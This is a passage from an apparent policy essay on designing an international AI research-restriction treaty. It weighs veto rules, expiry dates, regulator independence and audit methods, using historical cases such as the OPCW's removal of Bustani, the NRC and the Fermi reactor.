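If a company asks for a looser definition of prohibited research and the Research Controls division agrees, either country can veto the change and keep the old boundary. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement resists short-term pressure to weaken it because weakening requires consensus. Formal amendments do require consensus, but the text is less clear about changes to the research categories. Article XIV lets the Technical Body change definitions "subject to the Executive Council's veto power", which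 suggests that a change stands unless a country vetoes it. If both governments were distracted, an ordinary loosening would therefore stay in force, even though an emergency tightening would lapse.

Article III of the treaty by Scher and colleagues lists the articles whose technical definitions the Technical Body may propose to change. The list leaves out Article VIII, although Article VIII refers back to Article III for that procedure. The equivalent list in the earlier book treaty includes it. Scher and colleagues presumably didn't intend the omission, and the wording may just need fixing, but a company's lawyer could argue that the Technical Body has no power to propose changes to Article VIII's definitions.

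A bigger problem is that the Director-General can also use the emergency power to loosen the boundary. After a serious cyberattack, for example, the Director-General could decide that defenders urgently needed a prohibited training method and permit it for thirty days. Researchers could publish the method in that time, and it would stay public after the permission lapsed. A thirty-day loosening can therefore have permanent effects, even though a tightening of the same length may achieve very little. The drafters could fix this by limiting the emergency power to tightening.

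The book treaty, which MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls preliminary, handles disagreement differently. Under MIRI's *Article III*, the treaty's council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and no member has a veto. If the members can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. The table compares the two councils, assuming that every member votes and decides independently.

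| Chance that each member supports a change | Both of two members agree | At least 8 of 15 agree |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 5% |
| 60% | 36% | 79% |

The larger council is slightly better at stopping a change that few members like, but much more likely to pass one that most of them like. Passing popular changes more easily helps if the rules need tightening, but it is a serious weakness if companies have persuaded most governments to loosen rules that should stay strict. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept being outvoted on AI. Scher and colleagues say that their newer design reflects who holds power in the field, and that requiring few votes makes the agreement easier to adjust.

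### What happens when the two countries disagree

The Council has the same two members whatever the subject, but a deadlock has very different effects on different parts of the agreement.

| Subject of the deadlock | What stays in place | Effect on new methods |
|---|---|---|
| Research categories | The old wording | Research outside the wording stays legal |
| Limits on training computation | The old numbers | Legal training runs produce more capable models |
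| List of permitted techniques | The old list | Large training runs can't use methods that aren't on it |
| A single training run above 10^22 operations | No approval | The run doesn't start |

A deadlock over the research categories leaves the old wording in force, so any method it clearly covers stays prohibited. The deadlock matters most for unfamiliar approaches and for borderline cases such as a 20% saving in computation. National agencies would have to decide those cases themselves, and could easily disagree with each other.

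The technique list protects against deadlock much better. If the United States and China can't agree about the protein group's training method, nobody may use it in a run above 10^22 operations. The list has another weakness, because a deadlock would also keep a technique on it after the technique turned out to be dangerous. This is partly offset by the rule that inspectors from both countries have to approve each run above 10^22 operations in writing, so either government can stop a run even if every technique in it is on the list.

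This rule harms people who have nothing to do with the dispute. A group of hospitals that wanted to train a large diagnostic model with a new method might wait years while the two governments argued about tariffs. The Technical Body can create exemptions for medical technology, but either country can veto those too.

Unused methods could also accumulate. If small-scale research still made training 1.5 times more efficient each year, well under half the usual pace, five years of research would cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.6. Developers could use all those methods at once if the agreement collapsed.

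### Forbidden unless permitted

Governments could use several kinds of rule to protect a boundary, and each has a cost.

| Rule | If nobody can agree | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New research is forbidden unless permitted | It stays forbidden | Harmless work waits |
| Tightening is easier than loosening | The latest tightening stays | Mistaken bans last longer |
| The ban has an expiry date | The ban ends | Opponents of the ban only have to wait |
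| Exemptions have expiry dates | The exemptions end | Useful projects may stop |
| Loosening requires evidence named in advance | The old boundary stays | People work towards the test instead of safety |
| The treaty itself fixes the line | The line stays | The line goes out of date |

American nuclear secrecy has used the strictest of these defaults since 1946. The Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule covers even information that someone in a private company works out without seeing a government document. The 1946 Act allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to release only what it determined could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

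Congress loosened the rule in 1954 because it wanted a civilian nuclear industry, and companies couldn't build reactors without some of the secret data. The new Act let the Commission release information that posed no "undue risk", so officials could accept a small danger in return for a benefit. It also required the Commission to keep reviewing what it could release. If the Commission and the Defense Department disagreed about releasing data on the military use of weapons, the president would decide. MIRI's draft gives nobody the power to settle such a disagreement.

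The default also sometimes went too far. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer said he had used only public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the rule violates free speech. Scher and colleagues describe its constitutionality as unresolved.

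Secrecy also protected officials from embarrassment. In 1947 the Commission told staff not to release documents about experiments on humans if they might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The Energy Department, which inherited the nuclear programme, did not release a large amount of information about such experiments until the 1990s. Keeping it secret for so long probably didn't make a nuclear attack less likely.

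Cryptography shows how a strict rule can hold back a field with many civilian uses. Until 1996, American export rules treated it as a weapon, and Scher and colleagues note that the government used those rules to limit its wider development and use by private companies. Encryption now protects ordinary banking and shopping. General training methods are more like cryptography than bomb design because much of the economy could use them.

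A born-secret rule for AI would make the protein group's method illegal to share before the group knew what it had found. Article IX of MIRI's draft requires secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries like this. If researchers reported 10,000 new training methods a year and each took two days to review, the work would need about 90 full-time reviewers. That seems manageable for the United States and China, provided that the reviewers understood the methods and made most decisions within days.

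Forbidding every new method until a committee approves it is probably too strict for small experiments. It makes much more sense for large training runs, which are rare, expensive and more closely connected to the danger. The technique list already works this way.

### Making tightening easier than loosening

Governments could let either the United States or China tighten the boundary alone, but require both to agree before loosening it. Each country could then veto a bad loosening but not a needed tightening.

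A second veto also makes mistaken bans last longer. Suppose a ban turns out to be pointless, and one body has a 30% chance of lifting it at each yearly review. The ban would last 3.3 years on average. If a second body had to agree and did so 70% of the time, the average would rise to 4.8 years. If the second body decided independently and also had a 30% chance of agreeing, the average would rise to about 11 years.

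Lifting a mistaken ban doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. If the ban delayed a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year, an 11-year delay would lead to about 78,000 more deaths than a 3.3-year delay. The ban might also prevent anyone from discovering the mistake, since the research that could show it was unnecessary would be illegal. Scher and colleagues recognise part of this problem and want changes reviewed carefully, because overzealous officials could otherwise impose restrictions that burden the public for little benefit.

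Whether such losses are acceptable depends on how much the extra veto reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Counting only people alive today, a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the chance of human extinction would save about 80,000 lives on average, roughly as many as would be lost to the mistaken ban. Offsetting a hundred equally harmful bans would require a reduction of about 1 in 1,000. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone might easily believe that a second veto reduces the risk that much, but people who think the danger is remote would not, and they might also object to weighing certain losses against small changes in probability.

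A country could also abuse a rule that makes tightening easy. China could prohibit whichever method American companies had just developed, or the United States could do the same to Chinese companies. The drafters could reduce this risk by limiting how many tightenings each country may impose alone and making each one temporary. They already limit challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, to 20 a year in each country.

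A year would be better than thirty days for a temporary tightening, because a laboratory could repeat the relevant experiments in that time. The tightening could then continue if the results met a standard the body had published beforehand. If the experiments were too dangerous to run, that standard would have to let the tightening continue without them.

### Expiry dates and conditions for loosening

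Many governments would hesitate to sign an agreement without a clear way out. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveys major agreements on weapons and the environment and finds that none specifies conditions that would end the treaty entirely; they mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave. Finke thinks governments are more likely to break an agreement if it gives them too little freedom to change their minds about AI.

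Finke recommends that an agreement capping computation end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The conditions would need governments' approval. If governments couldn't accept them, they could agree to extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

This plan gives governments time to learn more before they choose a test, and it stops the new organisation from imposing conditions that are too strict or too lax. But if governments agreed on neither the conditions nor an extension, the cap would presumably end with the agreement, so a country that wanted to resume the race would only have to refuse both. In a simpler arrangement, with a renewal vote every five years, a ban would need three renewals to last 20 years. If each vote had an 80% chance of success,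 the ban would have only about a 51% chance of lasting that long.

Finke acknowledges other problems with fixed dates. Companies that expected the limit to end could spend the last year preparing much larger projects, and opponents of the limit would know exactly when to lobby. Renewal can also be fragile. The United States and Russia extended New START, the most recent treaty limiting their nuclear weapons, by five years in 2021, only days before it would have expired. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since run out.

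An expiry date works much better on an exemption than on the ban. India won such a date for smallpox research in 1999, but governments mistakenly set no new one when they extended the programme. A licence for prohibited AI research could end automatically after a year, so the company would have to persuade both countries again. Some useful projects would lose their licences because the two governments were quarrelling, but the body could issue new ones once the dispute ended.

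Naming in advance the evidence that would justify loosening the boundary, one of the tests of justified revision described earlier, would make it harder to invent reasons afterwards. Finke rates progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, as the most accurate kind of condition, but it is also one of the least tried in international agreements. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as an AI safety field with a years-long record of solving problems and an "established consensus" that its methods work. Those are sensible aims, but a lenient official could claim a consensus on the strength of almost any group of supportive experts.

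A precise test would leave less room for interpretation, but companies would have a strong incentive to pass it whether or not they had made AI safer. Finke gives an example from research on resisting misuse, in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had made passing the private test the condition for loosening the boundary, governments might have loosened it based on a result that no longer held a week later.

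The body should therefore specify who will run the test, how long it will last, and the pass mark. It should keep some of the test secret and require a second team to try to disprove the result. This would delay some justified loosening of the restrictions, and a company whose system had passed once would understandably complain. A year without AI accidents would be a worse test. Finke points out that a period without accidents under the restrictions doesn't show that development would be safe without them, and that someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an accident on purpose.

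### Fixing the line in the treaty

Governments could also put the most important limit in the treaty itself and make it hard to amend. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, sets its moratorium threshold in the article on general obligations. MIRI's draft also puts its training limits in the main text, but it lets the Technical Body change them, so being in the main text does little to protect them.

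Formal amendments to MIRI's draft aren't much harder. They take effect once the Executive Council agrees. The Council must explain them to the other member states, but those states don't vote. The two vetoes would work well against a loosening that helped only American or only Chinese companies, but not against one that both governments wanted for the benefits of a more capable model. Requiring approval from two thirds of all member states would add a check outside the two leading AI powers, but it would also slow down a needed tightening if that required an amendment too.

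People usually object to a fixed limit because algorithms improve. A treaty could deal with this by cutting the limit automatically, for example by a factor of three each year, unless governments agreed to stop. If governments deadlocked, the limit would keep falling rather than go out of date. But if the research ban worked and algorithms stopped improving, the limit at that rate would be 243 times too strict after five years and would block a lot of harmless science. Tying the cuts to measured progress would be safer, using a standard set of models and a method that the treaty specified. Officials would still have to judge whether the measurements were reliable.

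None of these rules binds a country that leaves. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country has to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it tried to build superintelligence after it left, the other members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Finke recommends four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement might build a competitive data centre in about that time and members would want time to respond. Longer notice gives the remaining members more protection, but a government that felt threatened might ignore it.

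The right to leave could also weaken the vetoes. If the United States threatened to withdraw unless China accepted a looser boundary, China might approve a change it considered unjustified to avoid losing the agreement.

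## Independence and outside checks

Vetoes and strict defaults do little good if a government can fire officials for applying them. The usual protections are fixed terms and limits on dismissal. Published reports, audits and appeals let outsiders notice when a boundary is failing.

### The removal of José Bustani

The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects countries under the 1993 convention, serves a four-year term, renewable once. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, took the post in 1997. In May 2000, a year early, the member states reappointed him by acclamation to a second term ending in May 2005.

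In February 2002 the United States asked Bustani to resign, alleging poor financial management, a lack of transparency and low staff morale. He has said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was preparing for war. He also alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

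The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records two votes on Bustani. In March, the OPCW's Executive Council voted on an American no-confidence motion, with 17 members in favor, 5 against and 18 abstaining. The motion failed because it needed the support of two thirds of all the members. The United States then called a special session of the full Conference, which dismissed Bustani in April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

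The Conference requires a two-thirds majority of only the countries that vote yes or no. The March motion would have passed under that rule, with 17 of 22 votes. Fewer than half of the countries present supported the April vote, so it would have failed under the Council's rule. The Council's treatment of abstentions protected Bustani better than his fixed term did, until the United States took the question to the Conference, which leaves abstentions out of the count.

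The tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations, ruled for Bustani in July 2003. It called the stated reasons for his dismissal "extremely vague". It held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, so member states could not end it at will. Dismissal might be lawful for grave misconduct, but only after a hearing before an independent and impartial body.

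By then the OPCW had long since replaced him, and he had not asked for his job back. The tribunal awarded him his lost pay, €50,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs, all to be paid by the organisation rather than the government that had campaigned against him. Such an award would probably not deter a government that wants a strict official removed.

The ruling may still help later officials. *Casenote*, a legal commentary, says that on one reading the ruling takes the law in a new direction by letting judges review a decision of an organisation's main political body. The OPCW had argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over a political decision. UNESCO settled that question in 1999 by writing the tribunal's jurisdiction into its director's contract, and an AI restriction body could copy the clause.

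### Recall under MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues give their Director-General the same four-year term, renewable once, and let the Executive Council recall the director. The draft states no grounds for recall and doesn't require a hearing. But the Council needs consensus for such decisions, so neither the United States nor China could remove the director alone, or by collecting other countries' votes as the United States did in 2002.

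That is a real improvement on the OPCW, but it leaves several ways to put pressure on the director.

- If both governments wanted a looser boundary, they could recall a strict director without explaining why.
- Reappointment also needs both, so either country can end a director's career at four years by doing nothing.
- The Council's members pay for the whole regular budget. If the two shared it equally, either could stop half the money, a much bigger threat than the one Bustani alleged.
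- If they couldn't agree on a successor, the post would stay empty, and nobody could use the thirty-day emergency power.

The people who would decide which research is prohibited have even less protection. Each state sends a representative to the Research Controls division, and the draft sets no term for them, so a government could presumably replace one whose vote it disliked. The Director-General can also disband technical divisions, including Research Controls.

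A director limited to a single term of seven or eight years would not have to please anyone to be reappointed. The drafters could also list the grounds for recall, require a hearing before an independent panel, and have the Council commit money several years ahead. These protections would make a captured or incompetent director just as hard to remove. That seems acceptable if the director, acting alone, can only tighten the boundary, but not if he or she can also loosen it, as the draft now allows.

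### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Congress gave its five commissioners fixed terms and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and set deadlines for its licensing decisions.

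Three weeks later, President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Hanson's term ran to 2029 (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner*, 2025). The dismissal email gave no reason. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying that organisations do better when their leaders "are rowing in the same direction". No president had fired a commissioner since the NRC's creation in 1975 (Washington Examiner, *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

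The NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules in September 2026, and two important changes became final that autumn.

- In October it let companies support a commercial application with analyses and test data from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already authorised.
- In November it set strict deadlines for the hearings in which outsiders can contest a licence, usually on a 12- or 18-month schedule, and reduced the documents that the parties must disclose.

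Critics of the October rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that it could bypass independent civilian review. The NRC responded that it would still review every application itself and had added wording to say that safety standards had not changed, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the final text also requires applicants to identify any difference between the demonstration and commercial reactors that could affect safety.

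None of this shows that American reactors have become less safe. Many people in both parties thought the NRC was too slow, and in 2024 Congress told it to work faster. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says the agency also gave way on some points, dropping plans to restrict representation by non-lawyers in hearings and to make objectors argue their full case before the NRC decided whether to hear it. Nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence, so the default still favours caution.

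The people who apply the default are in a weaker position, though. A commissioner who wants to delay a licence now knows what happened to Hanson, and that could influence a vote without anyone making a threat. The NRC has also lost many staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. A government can weaken a regulator this way without changing anyone's legal tenure, because overloaded reviewers will miss more problems.

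### What *Trump v. Slaughter* allows

In March 2025 Trump also fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency whose members had the same legal protection as Hanson. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection was unconstitutional. They also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it.

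Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must answer to voters for how officials use it and therefore must be able to dismiss them at will. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice, and that the historical record was much less clear than the majority claimed.

The majority's concern about accountability is reasonable for AI, because a committee that could outlaw a whole line of science, and whose members no elected official could remove, would have a great deal of power. But a president who wanted faster AI development could now dismiss every member who disagreed.

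The Supreme Court left the outer limits of executive power undefined. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the justices consider it executive power to write rules for private parties, decide cases against them and sue them. An American agency that licensed AI research and punished violations would do all three, so Congress probably couldn't protect its members from dismissal. In a separate ruling that day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

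The Research Service lists options that Congress still has, including Senate confirmation, quorums and supermajority votes. Suppose a restriction body had five seats, with no more than three held by the president's party, and needed four votes to loosen the boundary. The president could fire both opposition members, but the remaining three couldn't loosen anything until the Senate confirmed someone new. This works only if the law bases the threshold on all five seats, including vacant ones. If it required four fifths of the members in office, the remaining three could loosen the boundary if they all agreed.

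A quorum rule would protect a committee whose approval companies need, because the committee couldn't approve anything without enough members. But if research is allowed unless the committee prohibits it, firing members would block new prohibitions, just as leaving seats empty would.

Congress could also have a separate board review the committee's rulings. The Court left room to protect officials from removal if they exercise "no part of the executive power". A board that only re-examined rulings and published its findings, with no authority over companies, might qualify, though no court has yet said how much power it could have to demand documents. American law may therefore let a restriction body's reviewers be more independent than its members.

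### The Fermi reactor and public warnings

The case for letting someone publish a warning dates to 1956, when a group of companies wanted to build the Enrico Fermi plant near Detroit. The plant was to be a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards for an opinion. The committee replied in June that there wasn't enough information to be confident that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public.

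The Commission issued a construction permit in August anyway and kept the committee's report from the public. Congress learned of the warning because Thomas Murray, a dissenting commissioner, mentioned it in testimony. Without his testimony, the report might have stayed secret for years.

In 1957 Congress established the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in law. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to send the committee applications for power reactors and make its reports public, except for any secret material. The Commission could still reject a warning from the committee, but the public could see that it had done so.

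The committee's advice was not legally binding, and it did not stop the Fermi plant. Labour unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961, accepting that the Commission could leave the final safety decision until the plant was ready to operate. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident shows that the committee's question deserved an answer, but it doesn't prove that the committee was right in 1956, since it had asked for more evidence rather than predicted a blockage.

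Publicity may also lead committee members to soften a report they know newspapers will read, or to settle their disagreements before they write anything down. A committee that published only its agreed conclusions would lose much of the benefit of publicity.

Trump's 2025 order told the NRC to cut the same committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes the resulting rule, which takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December.

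| Function | Under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Reviews that the law requires | Continue, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues |
| Licence renewals | The NRC no longer has to refer them |
| Review of the NRC's safety research every three years | Ends |
| Power to recommend a new rule and get a reply within 90 days | Ends |
| Membership | At least 7; the law allows up to 15, and 9 served over the past year |

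The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change puts the committee's expertise "where it matters most", and the committee's own chairman supported it, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). They may be right that experts waste time on routine renewals, but the committee also lost its power to recommend rules, which was how it could raise problems that nobody had asked it about. An AI committee would have the same weakness if it saw only questions its parent agency considered novel.

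The part of the committee that Congress wrote into law in 1957 has survived an order to cut everything else. Functions the agency added by regulation were much easier to remove. If an AI restriction body is meant to publish its reasons and dissents, its statute or treaty should therefore require it to.

### Courts, dissents and second opinions

Five kinds of outside check could expose a restriction body's mistakes.

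| Check | What it can expose | Evidence | How to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Rulings that break the founding law | The judgment on Japanese research whaling | Delay, or a mandate too vague to violate |
| Published dissents | Objections that the majority ignored | Murray's testimony on the Fermi plant | Appoint only people who agree |
| A second body | Weak reasoning by the first | The drug advisers who rejected aducanumab | Overrule it, or choose members with the same background |
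| Repeat review of random rulings | An inconsistent standard | The experiment on animal research committees | Keep awkward cases off the list |
| Planted proposals | Approval of plainly bad projects | An undercover test of medical review boards | Tip off the members |

Courts have the most power but will tend to push toward loosening the boundary. To sue an American agency, someone usually has to show a concrete injury. A company that can't run its experiment has one, while a citizen who fears that the experiment slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe generally doesn't. Judges would therefore hear many complaints that the boundary was too strict and few that it was too loose. Congress could give a public official the right to appeal against permissive rulings, although the president could probably fire that official too.

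Committees need to protect dissenting members as well as publish their dissents. Keeping members' names secret would make reprisals harder, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking members' expertise and financial ties. It might be better to publish the names and each side's reasoning without saying who voted which way. The restriction body's staff could also report wrongdoing through a confidential channel run by another organisation. Scher proposes a confidential channel for people who know about secret AI projects, citing the US securities regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects.

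### Re-examining a random sample

A second panel could re-examine a random sample of the body's rulings each year without knowing the original results. If 5% of the rulings are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of containing at least one error. Reviewing 60 files a year would add little work for a body that makes thousands of decisions.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every error they see.

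| Rulings that are wrong | Errors that reviewers recognise | Chance of finding at least one in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 95% |
| 5% | Half | 78% |
| 5% | One in five | 45% |
| 1% | All | 45% |

The lower rows are quite plausible in AI. Two panels that both rely on small experiments will miss the same methods, and their agreement will look like proof of quality. Including some reviewers with different training, or some older rulings whose consequences are now known, would reduce the problem.

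Reviewers can also see errors where none exist. If each sound ruling had an independent 5% chance of drawing a wrong objection, a review of 60 sound rulings would produce at least one false alarm about 95% of the time. A single disputed ruling is therefore very weak evidence that the body is making mistakes. A third panel should examine each dispute, and the body should publish the number of wrong approvals and wrong refusals that remain after that review.

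Sampling is also a poor way to prevent a single disaster. If one approval among 1,000 rulings would release something as important as the transformer, a random sample of 60 rulings has only a 6% chance of including that approval. The body could improve the odds by re-examining every close decision in addition to the random sample. An outsider should draw the sample after the rulings are final, from a list that includes informal advice and projects that officials decided not to refer, because a lenient reading of the rules is easiest to hide there.

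### Planted proposals

A tester can check a committee's judgment by submitting a fake proposal with a clear right answer, which avoids arguments about what the committee should have decided. GAO, the congressional auditor, did this in 2009 with private boards that review medical experiments on people. Its investigators invented a company and a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens, then sent a proposed study of the gel to three boards. Two rejected it. The third approved it unanimously and closed within months of the test becoming public.

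This test shows whether a board can catch a plainly bad proposal. It persuades people in a way that statistics don't, because anyone can read the fake proposal and see what the board missed. But three boards are far too few to estimate how common the failure was.

Testers could check an AI restriction body by submitting proposals that disguise a forbidden training method as work on proteins or weather, then counting how often reviewers notice. If the body would wrongly approve one in ten such proposals, 20 tests would have about an 88% chance of revealing at least one wrongful approval. Testers should also submit harmless projects that sound alarming, to detect a body that refuses everything.

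Good tests would be hard to write. Reviewers would recognise a published method, and an unpublished one that worked would be dangerous to circulate. Testers could use methods that a secure laboratory had already studied for the restriction body, or change a known method enough that reviewers could not identify it by name. The field is also small, so reviewers might notice a laboratory they had never heard of. To avoid this, real laboratories could agree to submit tests under their own names.

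Scher also suggests sting operations, but to find researchers or chip owners willing to join a secret project. Like his other methods, these check whether people obey the rules. Somebody would have to check the rule-makers separately, since even perfect compliance would not prevent much if the rules permitted the wrong research.

### Rulings that are dangerous to publish

Openness can spread the dangerous ideas a committee is trying to contain. If the committee published a ruling that prohibited the protein group's method and explained that it cuts the cost of training language models by 40%, every reader would know what to try. Even disclosing only that such a method exists would encourage people to look for it.

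A committee could publish its permissions in full, apart from trade secrets, and keep only the details of its prohibitions secret. Researchers can usually publish permitted work anyway, so explaining why it was permitted reveals little more. Drift and capture mostly show up as permissions, so outsiders would see most of what they need to judge whether the boundary was loosening. The published permissions would also help evaders work out where the line was, but honest researchers need that information too.

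When the body prohibits research, it could publish the vote, the date and the rule it applied, and show the full ruling to outside reviewers with security clearance. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the ruling, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one word changes. When the ruling became public years later, readers could compute the hash again and confirm that nobody had rewritten the document.

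If a committee can keep its rulings secret, officials would be tempted to hide mistakes by claiming that disclosure is dangerous, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its records of human experiments. Someone outside the committee should be able to challenge each decision to keep a ruling secret, and the secrecy should expire unless the committee gives reasons for renewing it.

### Who hires the AI auditors

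Most of the AI checks that companies and legislators proposed in 2026 apply to companies, since no restriction body exists yet. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the promise. The White House accord that six technology companies signed that month includes an external auditor. The 2025 text of California's SB 813 bill lets the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get a defence in some lawsuits. The 2025 text of another California bill, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

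| Arrangement | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | Who can end the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company, by agreement | No law settles it | The company, by withdrawing access |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | The company, since the accord is voluntary |
| SB 813 | The company, from organisations the state has approved | Presumably the company | The company can switch; the state can withdraw approval |
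| AB 1405 | The client, from registered auditors | The client | The client |

In all four cases, the company being inspected has most of the control. State approval or registration could exclude frauds, but a company could still choose the most accommodating organisation on the list. Anthropic has gone a little further by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers, though the trust is part of the company's own governance.

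An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), suggests how much independence matters. Factories there had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the state regulator worked with the researchers to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and have other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less.

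The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeated measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure than progress towards superintelligence. Still, the experiment is much better evidence than anything available about AI auditors, and its design would be easy to copy. A public agency could charge AI companies a levy, assign evaluators by lottery, and move them every year or two to keep them from becoming too friendly with the staff.

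Khanna's planned bill comes closest to independence, because auditors inside each laboratory would report directly to a federal agency. The president could probably still dismiss the agency's leaders, who could then tell the auditors what to overlook. A company could also obstruct evaluators it had no power to dismiss by answering slowly or showing them only some of its experiments. The law should therefore let evaluators publish complaints about access without anyone's permission.
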